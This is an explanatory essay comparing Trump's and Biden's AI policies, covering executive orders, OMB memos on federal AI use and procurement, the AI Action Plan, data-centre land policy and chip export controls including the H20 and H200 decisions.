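# Continuity or Rupture? How Think Tanks and Lawyers Compare Trump's and Biden's AI Policies

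## What did Trump revoke, replace and leave in place?

Analysts disagree about whether Donald Trump, who returned to the US presidency in January 2025, broke with Joe Biden's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) or kept much of it under new names. CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw "a sharp reversal in approach" in Trump's main AI strategy (*US AI Action Plan Prioritizes Innovation*). Brookings looked at Trump's rules for federal agencies and found "a consistent through line" going back almost a decade (*New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, 2025).

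Both presidents made most of their AI policy by executive order, which is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Congress has passed narrower AI laws, for instance on research and on training for federal buyers, but no general one. A president can revoke any predecessor's executive order without asking Congress, so most of this policy is easy to undo. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives the example of a 1992 order on what federal contractors must tell their employees about joining unions. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each reversed the policy they inherited.

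### The sequence of orders

Trump had an AI policy before Biden did, and part of the argument about continuity turns on that. The main steps were these:

- In February 2019, during his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative to promote and coordinate research.
- In December 2020 he signed Executive Order 13960, a common set of principles for how federal agencies design, buy and use AI.
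- Biden's 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, followed on 30 October 2023. It contained over 100 requirements for agencies, by the count in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office.
- On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked it. It was one of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda that he cancelled with a single signature, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
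- On 23 January 2025 he signed his own January 2025 AI order, Executive Order 14179. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) makes American "global AI dominance" the national policy and gives the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.
- In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced Biden's two memos on how agencies use and buy AI with two new ones.
- On 23 July 2025 the administration published the AI Action Plan, a list of about a hundred recommended federal actions, and Trump signed three related orders.
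- In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. The law firm Taft, in *Executive Order 14148*, describes its target as state AI regulation that the administration considers burdensome and fragmented.
- On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), it gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before they release their most advanced models.
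- On 5 June 2026 he replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security.

Biden never revoked Trump's 2019 and 2020 executive orders on AI, and GAO still counted both among the sources of agencies' AI duties in July 2025. Some of the policies Trump appears to have kept from Biden began in Trump's own first term. For example, federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, a practice that Trump's first administration began, Biden's expanded and Trump's second has continued.

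The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* made the case for continuity in May 2024, before the election. It compared presidential action on AI and quantum technology from 2017 to 2024 and found "substantial and surprising overlap". For example, when Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, his officials relied on the foreign direct product rule, which Trump's officials had already used against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The institute also found two differences, in cooperation with allies and in the scope of Biden's 2023 AI order. It thought a re-elected Trump might keep parts of that order and repeal its testing and reporting mandate, but it could not tell whether a second Trump administration, with different staff, would follow its own rhetoric more closely than the first had. Because the study predates Trump's second term, it can serve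 only as a baseline for judging that term.

### What revoking an order cancels

An executive order mostly directs agencies to act, and agencies had done most of what Biden's AI order required by the time Trump revoked it in January 2025. Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), published two days after the revocation, notes that Biden's officials reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order, apart from a few with 2025 deadlines. The revocation ended the order's instructions but did not cancel the memos, appointments and offices that agencies had produced in response. Someone with authority over each of those has to withdraw it separately.

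How hard that is depends on the form the work took. Duties that existed only in the order ended immediately. The news site Axios noted in January 2025 that much of Biden's order was already in place across the agencies, but developers of the most advanced models no longer had to share safety test results with the government.

Removing guidance takes a further step, but usually an easy one. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* explains that an agency can normally rescind guidance without public consultation. Biden's two OMB memos were guidance, and they stayed in effect for more than two months after Trump revoked the order behind them. A finished regulation is harder to remove because the agency must repeat the full rule-making procedure to repeal it. A regulation still in draft is the easiest to stop, since officials can decline to finish it. Trump ordered a general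 freeze on new rules in his first week. At the time, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* predicted that some products of Biden's order would survive while others were more vulnerable.

Trump revoked Biden's orders without immediately cancelling what agencies had done under them. In section 3 of the revocation order, he told two White House policy directors to review all those actions and gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Three days later, in section 5 of the January 2025 AI order, he told advisers to look for actions taken under Biden's AI order that stood in the way of the new policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Actions the reviewers did not flag stayed in place. Brookings wrote that the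 repeal "did not address" the agencies' earlier actions, which slightly understates its effect, since the revocation order put them all under review.

In the spring of 2025, it was unclear how much the review would eliminate. In *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence*, Box expected that a careful reading might find "less change than anticipated". Much of Biden's order concerned goals that Trump's team shared, such as attracting talent and helping start-ups.

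### Four levels of comparison

A verdict of continuity or rupture means little until one knows what its author compared. There are four main candidates:

- stated aims, meaning what a president says the policy is for;
- legal instruments, meaning the orders, memos and regulations in force;
- institutions, meaning the offices and posts that carry the policy out;
- conduct in practice, meaning what officials actually do.

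The analysts do not sort their claims this way themselves, but it helps to do it for them.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the national security memorandum of June 2026 replaced a Biden document that had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Nguyen and Michael Horowitz reviewed the memorandum side by side for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and came away with different impressions. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" once he set the rhetoric aside, mainly because Trump, like Biden, holds human commanders responsible for what military AI does.

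Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official who was its first chief responsible AI officer, stressed that the two administrations differ in who does the testing. Biden had sent advanced models to a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing. Trump brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of their contracts. Horowitz was comparing the policies' aims and Nguyen their institutions, so both can be right. Horowitz also doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use, whatever its wording.

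Sorting the claims does not resolve every disagreement. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* concludes that the same memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little idea how to protect them. Horowitz and EPIC would probably disagree even with the same information, because Horowitz gives weight to a principle that survived and EPIC to the procedures that would put such principles into effect.

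Trump replaced Biden's government-wide AI orders and guidance but kept at least one of the policies they contained. GAO's list of agencies' AI duties in July 2025, six months after Biden left office, draws on five statutes, six executive orders and three OMB documents. All the orders and OMB documents date from Trump's two terms. Yet one of the listed duties is that each agency must have a chief AI officer, a post that Biden's administration created.

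Conduct is the hardest level to observe from published documents. Hendrix and Lennett (2026) warn that their *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* covers only what the White House published and misses what departments such as Commerce did. That omission can be large. In the June 2026 order, Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later Commerce used export controls, which require a government licence for sales abroad, to force two models by the developer Anthropic out of public use. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, treats that episode as licensing in practice.

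### WilmerHale's inventory of April 2025

*Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach*, which the law firm WilmerHale published for business clients about three months into Trump's second term, was one of the earliest analyses to find continuity. It checked which of Biden's AI policies Trump had not yet changed and concluded that "there may be more continuity than some expect". Its evidence came mostly from legal instruments, and some of it has held up better than the rest.

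Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 remained in force until 5 June 2026, fifteen months past the deadline for the review Trump had ordered. In it, Biden told agencies to adopt AI quickly and asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider making it easier for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. WilmerHale noted that Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also wanted faster purchasing. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, the law professor Goodman (2025) called the memorandum's rescission "the next shoe to drop", and it was rescinded more than a year later. She also expected Trump's officials to "trash" Biden's approach, which is harder to reconcile with Horowitz's reading of the replacement.

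Biden's AI infrastructure order, signed six days before he left office, also stayed in force at first. In it, he directed the defence and energy departments each to find at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for AI data centres. WilmerHale observed that neither department had publicly listed a site by the 28 February deadline, so the order remained in force but little was happening under it. Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), and in the same document told departments to offer federal land for data centres.

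The lawyers were more cautious about the Diffusion Rule, Biden's January 2025 limit on how much AI computing power most countries could buy. Commerce was not due to enforce it until 15 May, and WilmerHale expected significant changes. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. In March 2026, Commerce also withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

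One of two questions WilmerHale left open was whether Trump's officials would finish the reporting rule, which Commerce had proposed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule would have required developers of the most powerful models to report regularly on their training plans, who held the finished models, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. WilmerHale saw no sign that Trump's officials would finish it. By December 2026 they apparently had neither finished it nor formally withdrawn it.

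The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that tested advanced models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some AI companies had asked the administration to preserve the institute, and others wanted to turn it into a single "front door" to the government.

None of the three Biden instruments that WilmerHale found still in place in April 2025 remained at the end of 2026. The firm's inventory was therefore a poor guide to the law, though its lawyers hedged it with "not yet" and "so far". A new president who has left a document alone for three months may approve of it, or his staff may not have reached it. The activities behind the instruments outlasted them. Trump's officials still wanted faster military purchasing of AI and still offered federal land to data centre builders.

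WilmerHale also suggested that the administration might come to see some central safety and testing standards as helpful to companies. That was a bold guess in the spring of 2025, two months after Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that he had not come "to talk about AI safety". Trump moved some way towards that view with the June 2026 order.

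## Did Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI survive?

Trump's April 2025 memo on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, retains most of the duties in the Biden memo it replaced, M-24-10. Trump's officials removed protections for equity and for individuals' right to know that AI had affected them. Agencies have since published patchy evidence that they apply the remaining duties.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought (2025), is dated 3 April 2025 and allowed agencies 365 days. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) confirms the deadline. Brookings wrongly gives 15 April 2025 for the new memos and 15 April 2026 for the deadline.

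### The case for continuity

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a Berkeley Technology Law Journal article by a computer scientist and a law professor, makes the most detailed case. It compares the two memos on use and finds "a surprising degree of continuity". Sorelle Friedler worked in Biden's White House, where she co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 white paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems. She also contributed to Biden's memo, so she has some reason to see its contents preserved in the new one. But she would also be quick to notice what was missing, and the article openly discusses what was lost.

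In a Brookings piece, *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) argue that both administrations identify particular kinds of AI as high-impact, make named officials responsible for them, forbid their use until safeguards are in place, specify those safeguards, and publish what agencies use AI for. The administrations disagree on whether agencies should correct unfair outcomes that the law does not already forbid, and on whether to tell people that AI has affected them.

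The memos support most of this. The table compares Vought's provisions with those of Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither memo covers AI in national security systems.

| Provision | Biden's memo (M-24-10) | Trump's memo (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | Required in every agency | Required in every agency |
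| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly | Yearly |
| AI that needs safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Core minimum practices | Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, public feedback | The same |
| Systems that fall short | Agency must stop using them from 1 December 2024; extensions of up to a year | Agency must stop using them from 3 April 2026 |
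| Waivers | Chief AI Officer decides, tells OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary | The same |
| Small pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them |
| Tests for unequal performance between demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No explicit requirement |
| Notice to people whom an AI-based decision harms | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |

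Merging the two risk categories widened the rules in one respect. Young required appeals and public feedback only for rights-impacting AI, while Vought applies both to all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" or "where appropriate". Young had already required public disclosure of waivers, which Brookings presents as an addition by Trump's officials.

The Chief AI Officers kept their posts, but according to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a trade news site, they should now serve as "change agents and AI advocates" instead of "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The fact sheet exaggerates the change, because Vought still makes them responsible for overseeing compliance with the risk rules.

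The inventories also kept more of their content than seemed likely earlier in 2025, when Friedler and Selbst did not know whether agencies would still have to report on risks. Later that year, OMB decided that they would. For each high-impact system in full use, agencies must state whether they have tested it, assessed its impact, had it independently reviewed and set up an appeal process. They must also list any demographic variables that a system uses. But they may now report twenty common uses collectively, such as drafting documents or unlocking phones by facial recognition.

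Trump's memo is about a third shorter than Biden's, which makes some cuts hard to interpret. For example, in Biden's memo Young wanted agencies to show that AI was better suited to a task than the alternatives, while in Trump's Vought asks only for a comparison with existing processes. Friedler and Selbst could not tell whether Vought meant to weaken the requirement or just to shorten the memo.

Their appendix can be a little misleading as evidence that Biden's rules survived, because it covers an earlier step. It compares Biden's paragraph on testing with the matching one in the AI Bill of Rights to show how much OMB had borrowed. Trump's paragraph omits the borrowed sentences, including the one about making test conditions as close as possible to real use. Vought did keep, nearly word for word, Young's advice for agencies that cannot see a vendor's code, which is to query the system and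 observe its outputs, or have the vendor run the agency's test data through it.

The law requires some of this continuity. Statutes from 2020 and 2022 oblige OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the 2020 statute requires it to address civil rights. Some of the staff were also the same, including Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official in Trump's second term who had worked on AI policy under Biden and in Trump's first term. Friedler and Selbst explain the continuity by arguing that any large government needs a document of this kind, which they call an "intermediate instrument", to turn broad principles into steps that very different agencies can follow.

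That explains the memo's existence better than its contents. Canada does the same job with a questionnaire that scores each system's risk, and the score determines how much scrutiny the system gets. The instruction to set minimum practices came from Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked, so OMB could apparently have dropped the practices and the duty to switch off systems that fail them. It kept both, which is the best evidence that the continuity was deliberate.

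### What Trump's officials dropped

Young told agencies to look for significant differences in how well a rights-impacting system worked across demographic groups. They had to reduce any differences that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. Vought tells agencies to watch for adverse impacts, including breaches of civil rights law, and to apply "appropriate mitigations".

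Friedler and Selbst allow that some of this could be tidying up, but they doubt it. The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the memo. Trump also ordered the government to stop recognising disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can count as discrimination because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Friedler and Selbst consider this doctrine much more important for algorithms than the rules against deliberate discrimination. An agency that checks only for unlawful discrimination, and follows the president's view of what is unlawful, therefore has much less to check for.

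Vought also removed the duty to notify people of adverse AI-based decisions and the right to choose a human alternative. Similar protections remain only for pilot projects, where people should be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to decide.

Both memos list purposes for which agencies must presume that AI needs safeguards. Vought's list omits several of Young's:

- protecting elections and voting infrastructure;
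- most uses in education, such as detecting cheating, influencing admissions and deciding who is eligible for student aid;
- imitating a person's voice or likeness without consent;
- detecting emotions or deception;
- advising on adoption, child custody and child protection.

These uses are not exempt. Vought's definition of high-impact AI still mentions access to education, for example, but an agency now has to determine for itself that such a system qualifies.

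A less conspicuous change affects everything still on the list. Under Young, the presumption applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, whereas under Vought it applies only if AI is "a principal basis" for the decision. Young had already used the second phrase in her general definitions, and a Chief AI Officer could rely on it to take a system off the list. But she let only the Chief AI Officer make that decision, and required a report to OMB within 30 days. Vought lets another official decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasoning if it asks.

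### One fraud detector, two memos

An agency might use an AI system to score claims for a federal benefit and stop payment on those it flags as suspicious. Both memos list detecting fraud against government services, so safeguards are presumed to apply. Under either memo, the agency must test the system before launch, assess its impact, have it reviewed by someone who did not help build it, train the staff who read the scores, monitor the results and give claimants a route to human review.

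Biden's memo added further duties. The agency had to check whether the system performed worse for some groups, and whether details such as an address served as a proxy for race. It had to consider consulting outside experts or civil society groups, though not the people under suspicion. It also had to tell the claimant that AI had led to the decision. Young's examples of decisions that require notice include "deeming a transaction fraudulent", although an agency could delay the notice during an active investigation. Claimants could not opt out, because she exempted systems used solely against fraud.

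Under Trump's memo, the claimant can still appeal if the agency considers an appeal appropriate, but the agency doesn't have to reveal that software raised the flag. Friedler and Selbst give nearly the same example and worry that people will lose services without knowing enough to contest the decision.

Now suppose an investigator reviews every flagged claim before payment stops. The score still significantly influences who is investigated, so Biden's presumption applies unless the Chief AI Officer rules otherwise. Under Trump's memo, an official can argue that the investigator's findings, not the score, are the principal basis for stopping payment. If that argument succeeds, none of the minimum practices is required.

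### Buying AI and the order against "woke AI"

Brookings' best-known verdict, that the continuity is "more striking than the change", is about Biden's and Trump's memos on buying AI. Goodman, writing for Tech Policy Press, compared the same memos and concluded that Trump's "all but erases" Biden's. Brookings based its verdict on general principles, finding that both memos favour competition among vendors, attention to risk and cooperation between agencies. Goodman based hers on what vendors had to do, and found that Trump's officials had dropped the rules on labelling AI-generated content and the requirement to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework.

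Her claim that the testing requirements are gone is overstated, because contracts under the new purchasing memo must still comply with the minimum practices in M-25-21, as Friedler and Selbst point out. Her larger argument is stronger. Biden's officials wanted to use government spending to make safer AI the norm across the market, and she saw "very little interest" in that under Trump. She noted one exception, vendor lock-in, where Trump's memo places more emphasis than Biden's on systems that agencies can replace.

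Three months later Trump did start using federal purchasing to shape AI models, but for a different purpose. In July 2025, alongside the AI Action Plan, he signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to Friedler and Selbst, it aims to keep agencies from buying or using large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that developers have designed to promote diversity, equity and inclusion in their answers. OMB followed up in December 2025 with memo M-26-04, telling agencies to write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts for large language models.

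This is the clearest break in the government's rules for its own AI. Biden's officials asked whether a system treated groups of people unequally, while Trump's ask whether a developer has built political views into it. Trump's officials still use contracts to influence what companies build, a method Goodman had associated with Biden.

### Have agencies complied?

In FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, agreed that the new memo kept the core requirements "on paper" but questioned how faithfully officials would follow them. He was particularly worried about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the inventories leave out DOGE's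 efforts to use AI, so they cannot show whether it followed the requirements.

Brookings counted over 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% from 2024. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact. In 2024 they had labelled 351 as rights- or safety-impacting, a larger share of a smaller total. (Friedler and Selbst give a lower figure for 2024, 227.) Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years, and 85% of those that carried a risk label under Biden kept one under Trump. So the high-impact category, which merged the two earlier ones, mostly covers the same systems, as Friedler and Selbst had expected from the text of the rules.

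The exceptions are less reassuring. Agencies removed the label from 32 matched uses, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department. In more than half of the cases, they said AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found another 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Friedler thought it might be a loophole for officials who didn't want their systems covered. Her criticism also applies to the definition in Biden's memo, but the memo's wider presumption made the phrase harder to exploit.

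Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in full use lacked some of the required information on safeguards. This does not prove that agencies skipped the safeguards, and they had to publish these inventories by 28 January 2026, two months before the compliance deadline. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their entries around the compliance deadline, with some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. It did not report any agency switching a system off, which the memo requires when a system falls short.

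Vought's memo weakened the rules for a while by giving agencies another year to comply. Biden's deadline had passed on 1 December 2024, seven weeks before he left office. Compliance had not been good under Biden either. Friedler and Selbst found in the 2024 inventory that the Department of Veterans Affairs had extensions for almost all of its 145 risky uses. The Justice Department took no extensions, but it listed the key risks of every system it had to assess as "None", including those of a gunshot detector with a known record of false alarms.

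The assessments that Veterans Affairs did complete in 2024 were thorough. For a model that predicts veterans' risk of suicide, the department warned that doctors might rely too heavily on the score and that bias could distort who got care. Friedler told FedScoop that the department's 2025 entries no longer had that level of detail. She accepted that staff might still be doing the work without publishing it, but said the omission gave her "a lot less confidence" that they were.

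## Do the two administrations share an industrial policy and a China policy?

Trump has kept much of Biden's industrial policy for AI, meaning government action to build up the industry with land, permits, finance and trade rules. Both presidents offered federal help to build data centres and chip factories in the United States, though Trump attached fewer environmental and social conditions. They differ more on China. Trump still uses export controls, but in January 2026 his officials opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Under Biden's licensing policy, officials would have refused such sales by default.

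### Rival readings of the AI Action Plan

Most of the published comparisons date from the days after 23 July 2025, when the White House released the AI Action Plan. Sam Winter-Levy, in Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, saw "notable continuity" despite the change in rhetoric and named three goals the administrations shared: helping American AI companies grow, getting agencies to use more AI, and reforming permits and regulation so that developers could get enough computing power and electricity. WilmerHale's *Top Takeaways* had listed the same three goals a day earlier.

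These two texts both support continuity, but it is safer to count them as one argument that appeared in two places, because they are not independent. *Top Takeaways From Trump's AI Action Plan* (Geltzer, Evers and colleagues, 2025) is the version that WilmerHale placed with a legal news service. Winter-Levy is not among the five lawyers who wrote it, but one of them, Joshua Geltzer, also writes for Just Security. He previewed the plan there five days before its release and discussed it with Winter-Levy on the site's podcast. The two texts also share wording, such as "how it intends to win the AI race".

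Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found "more continuity than it may appear" from Trump's first term through Biden's to the Action Plan, citing infrastructure, chip manufacturing and the effort to outdo foreign rivals in innovation and talent. Talent is the weakest of his examples because the plan does not address immigration. Winter-Levy called this a critical omission, since around half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The administration was also making it harder for skilled immigrants to enter the country.

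Brookie's colleague Trey Herr thought Trump's officials had "essentially rebranded and relaunched" some of Biden's priorities, including the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points to a difference in the subsidies' conditions that Herr leaves out. Biden's officials had asked companies for commitments in return for the money, such as childcare for workers, while Trump's officials promise in the plan to remove "all extraneous policy requirements".

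The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* makes the strongest claim of continuity. It treats industrial policy itself, which is fairly new for the United States, as something Trump took over from Biden. Its best example is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power. Trump's officials backed it in the plan while cutting other science funding. The article is less reliable on data centres, because it traces the policy of building them on federal land to Biden's 2023 AI order. WilmerHale traces it to the infrastructure order Biden signed in January 2025, which is the better match.

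On the other side, Elly Rostoum of CEPA applied her verdict of "sharp reversal" to industrial policy and national security as well as to regulation. She was wrong to list procurement safeguards among the things Trump had removed, since OMB still applies its minimum practices to federal AI contracts. She was closer to the truth about civil rights audits, because OMB did drop the explicit tests for unequal performance. Rostoum also declared Biden's "high-fence approach" to advanced AI gone, but in the plan Trump's officials recommend stricter enforcement of chip controls and new controls on components of chipmaking machines.

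Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes "another stark and deliberate pivot" from managing risk towards deregulation and speed. This only partly contradicts the case for continuity, because Winter-Levy and Brookie also found a break over guardrails but gave more weight to the investment goals.

*The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, written by Brandt, Duffy and colleagues for the Council on Foreign Relations, contains seven assessments, of which Sebastian Mallaby's comes closest to reconciling the two camps. He credits Biden with balancing three objectives: staying ahead of China, spreading AI through the economy, and limiting the risks. Trump, he argues, pursues the first two "at the expense of the third". Whether that is a rupture or continuity with an omission depends on whether one thinks limiting the risks was the point of Biden's policy.

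Mallaby's main evidence is Trump's support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He says Biden's officials had "ducked the challenge" of restricting them, and that Trump has decided to "stick with openness". The American Enterprise Institute's *The AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the same policy one of the "most striking departures" from Biden. Both descriptions are fair, because neither president restricted open models, but Trump's officials promote them as a strategic priority, while Biden's were wary of them.

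Several prominent think tanks took no overall position on continuity, and a tally of verdicts should leave them out:

- At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Girishankar (2025), in *Experts React*, praised the plan's ambition and listed five obstacles to carrying it out, including unstable tariffs and a shortage of workers.
- CSET mostly summarised the plan, and the contrast over chip subsidies was a passing remark.
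- The panel in AEI's *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) found it "directionally right" but doubted that agencies had the staff and money. Like AEI's other article, it notes a shift on open models without judging the rest against Biden's policy.
- On a Lawfare podcast recorded hours after the release, Frazier, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, heard from Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress. Fist liked the proposals on science and energy, but thought agencies were unlikely to act on them without mandatory deadlines.

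### Federal land for data centres

Biden's infrastructure order was still in force in April 2025, when the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites suitable for data centres. WilmerHale says the department was carrying out work begun late in Biden's term. Three months later Trump revoked the order and signed his own.

The new order was less of a change than the revocation implied. According to Latham & Watkins, Trump gave the job of finding federal land to the departments of Defense, Energy and the Interior. WilmerHale noted that Biden had involved only those three departments, while Trump's Action Plan calls on every agency with large landholdings to offer land. The plan only makes recommendations, however, whereas the order binds agencies. Trump also told the Environmental Protection Agency to identify polluted sites that developers could reuse.

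Trump's order is more distinctive in the help it offers. The Commerce Department is to support qualifying projects with loans, grants, tax incentives or promises to buy their output. A data centre project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or if it protects national security. Factories and power plants that supply data centres can also qualify, and four department heads can designate other projects.

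The order also tries to shorten environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, and Trump declared that the new financial support does not count as one. He also told agencies to look for "categorical exclusions", types of activity that they can exempt from review. Fist explained that an agency can't exempt a whole nuclear reactor this way, but it may be able to exempt soil sampling or the installation of transformers, which add months to a project. He expected a moderate effect at best and said only Congress could fix the underlying law.

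The two infrastructure policies differ most on energy. The Diplomat lists support for clean energy among the things Trump abandoned. Trump's order covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, and CSET noted that the plan leaves out wind and solar. Leslie Abrahams of CSIS objected that nothing in the order stops utilities from passing the cost of new power lines and plants on to households.

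### What the administration carried out

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The audit correctly concludes that a majority have made progress, but its standard is lenient. "Completed" means that an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme. The Wilson Center acknowledges this and reports that it found no finished data centres, added megawatts or measurable cut in permitting times that it could attribute to the plan.

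The Energy Department has chosen four of its 16 sites on federal land for a first round. At one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, the government has picked a company to negotiate a lease, but the project still needs permits and safety reviews. Two projects, in Richmond and in Ohio, have entered a federal program that coordinates permits.

Some of the Wilson Center's findings bear on continuity, though it did not set out to measure it. The research computing programme that The Diplomat singled out has now supported more than 600 research teams. In biosecurity, Trump's officials promised stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement for Biden's 2024 screening framework, so that framework still applies by default to researchers with federal funding.

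### Chip exports before the H200

Winter-Levy dates export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Trump's first term. The approach does date from then, as the measures against Huawei show, but Biden introduced the controls on AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. Trump therefore inherited a stricter version of a policy he had helped to start.

Trump's first large change concerned countries other than China. In May 2025 he dropped the Diffusion Rule and its limits on sales of computing power, and announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. WilmerHale saw both moves as victories for those who want to sell American technology widely, partly to crowd out rivals, rather than keep it scarce. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called Biden's approach to AI exports "really restrictive" and welcomed the move to offering allies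 complete packages of chips, software, models and applications.

The July 2025 export order turned that idea into a programme, but the packages must still comply with US export controls. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council thought those controls would limit what companies could offer. Trump removed Biden's limits much faster than he built the alternative. By late August 2026, Commerce had received 78 applications but had not publicly named a winner.

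Early commentators on China policy focused on another Nvidia chip, the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* explains that Nvidia designed it to stay within US export limits for China. Trump's officials stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, so they first went further than Biden and then largely returned to his position. Rostoum cited the decision to allow sales as proof that Trump had abandoned Biden's restrictions, but this history makes it poor evidence for that.

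Their reasons had changed, though. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, wanted to keep America's adversaries "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, supporters of the sales argued that without Nvidia's chips China would switch to Huawei's. Opponents replied that Huawei's chips were not good enough, and that to make China dependent, America should sell it finished systems, including cloud services, instead of parts for building its own. Doshi could not tell in July 2025 whether the H20 decision was a one-off or the start of a more permissive policy.

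The Diplomat guessed that the H20 decision was a one-off. It mentioned speculation that Nvidia was only clearing its stock, and thought the general policy of limiting sales of the most advanced chips might continue. Six months later, the administration eased its policy on a chip much more powerful than the H20.

### One H200 order under two policies

Unlike the H20, the H200 is a chip that companies use to train advanced AI models as well as run them. Suppose the Chinese internet company Alibaba wants to buy 10,000 H200s.

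Under Biden's policy, Nvidia would have had to apply to the Commerce Department for an export licence. Officials would have applied a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise, so Nvidia had little reason to apply.

Under the policy of January 2026, Nvidia still needs a licence, but officials judge each application individually, subject to security conditions and a cap on volume. Nvidia brings approved chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan into the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff, before they go to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

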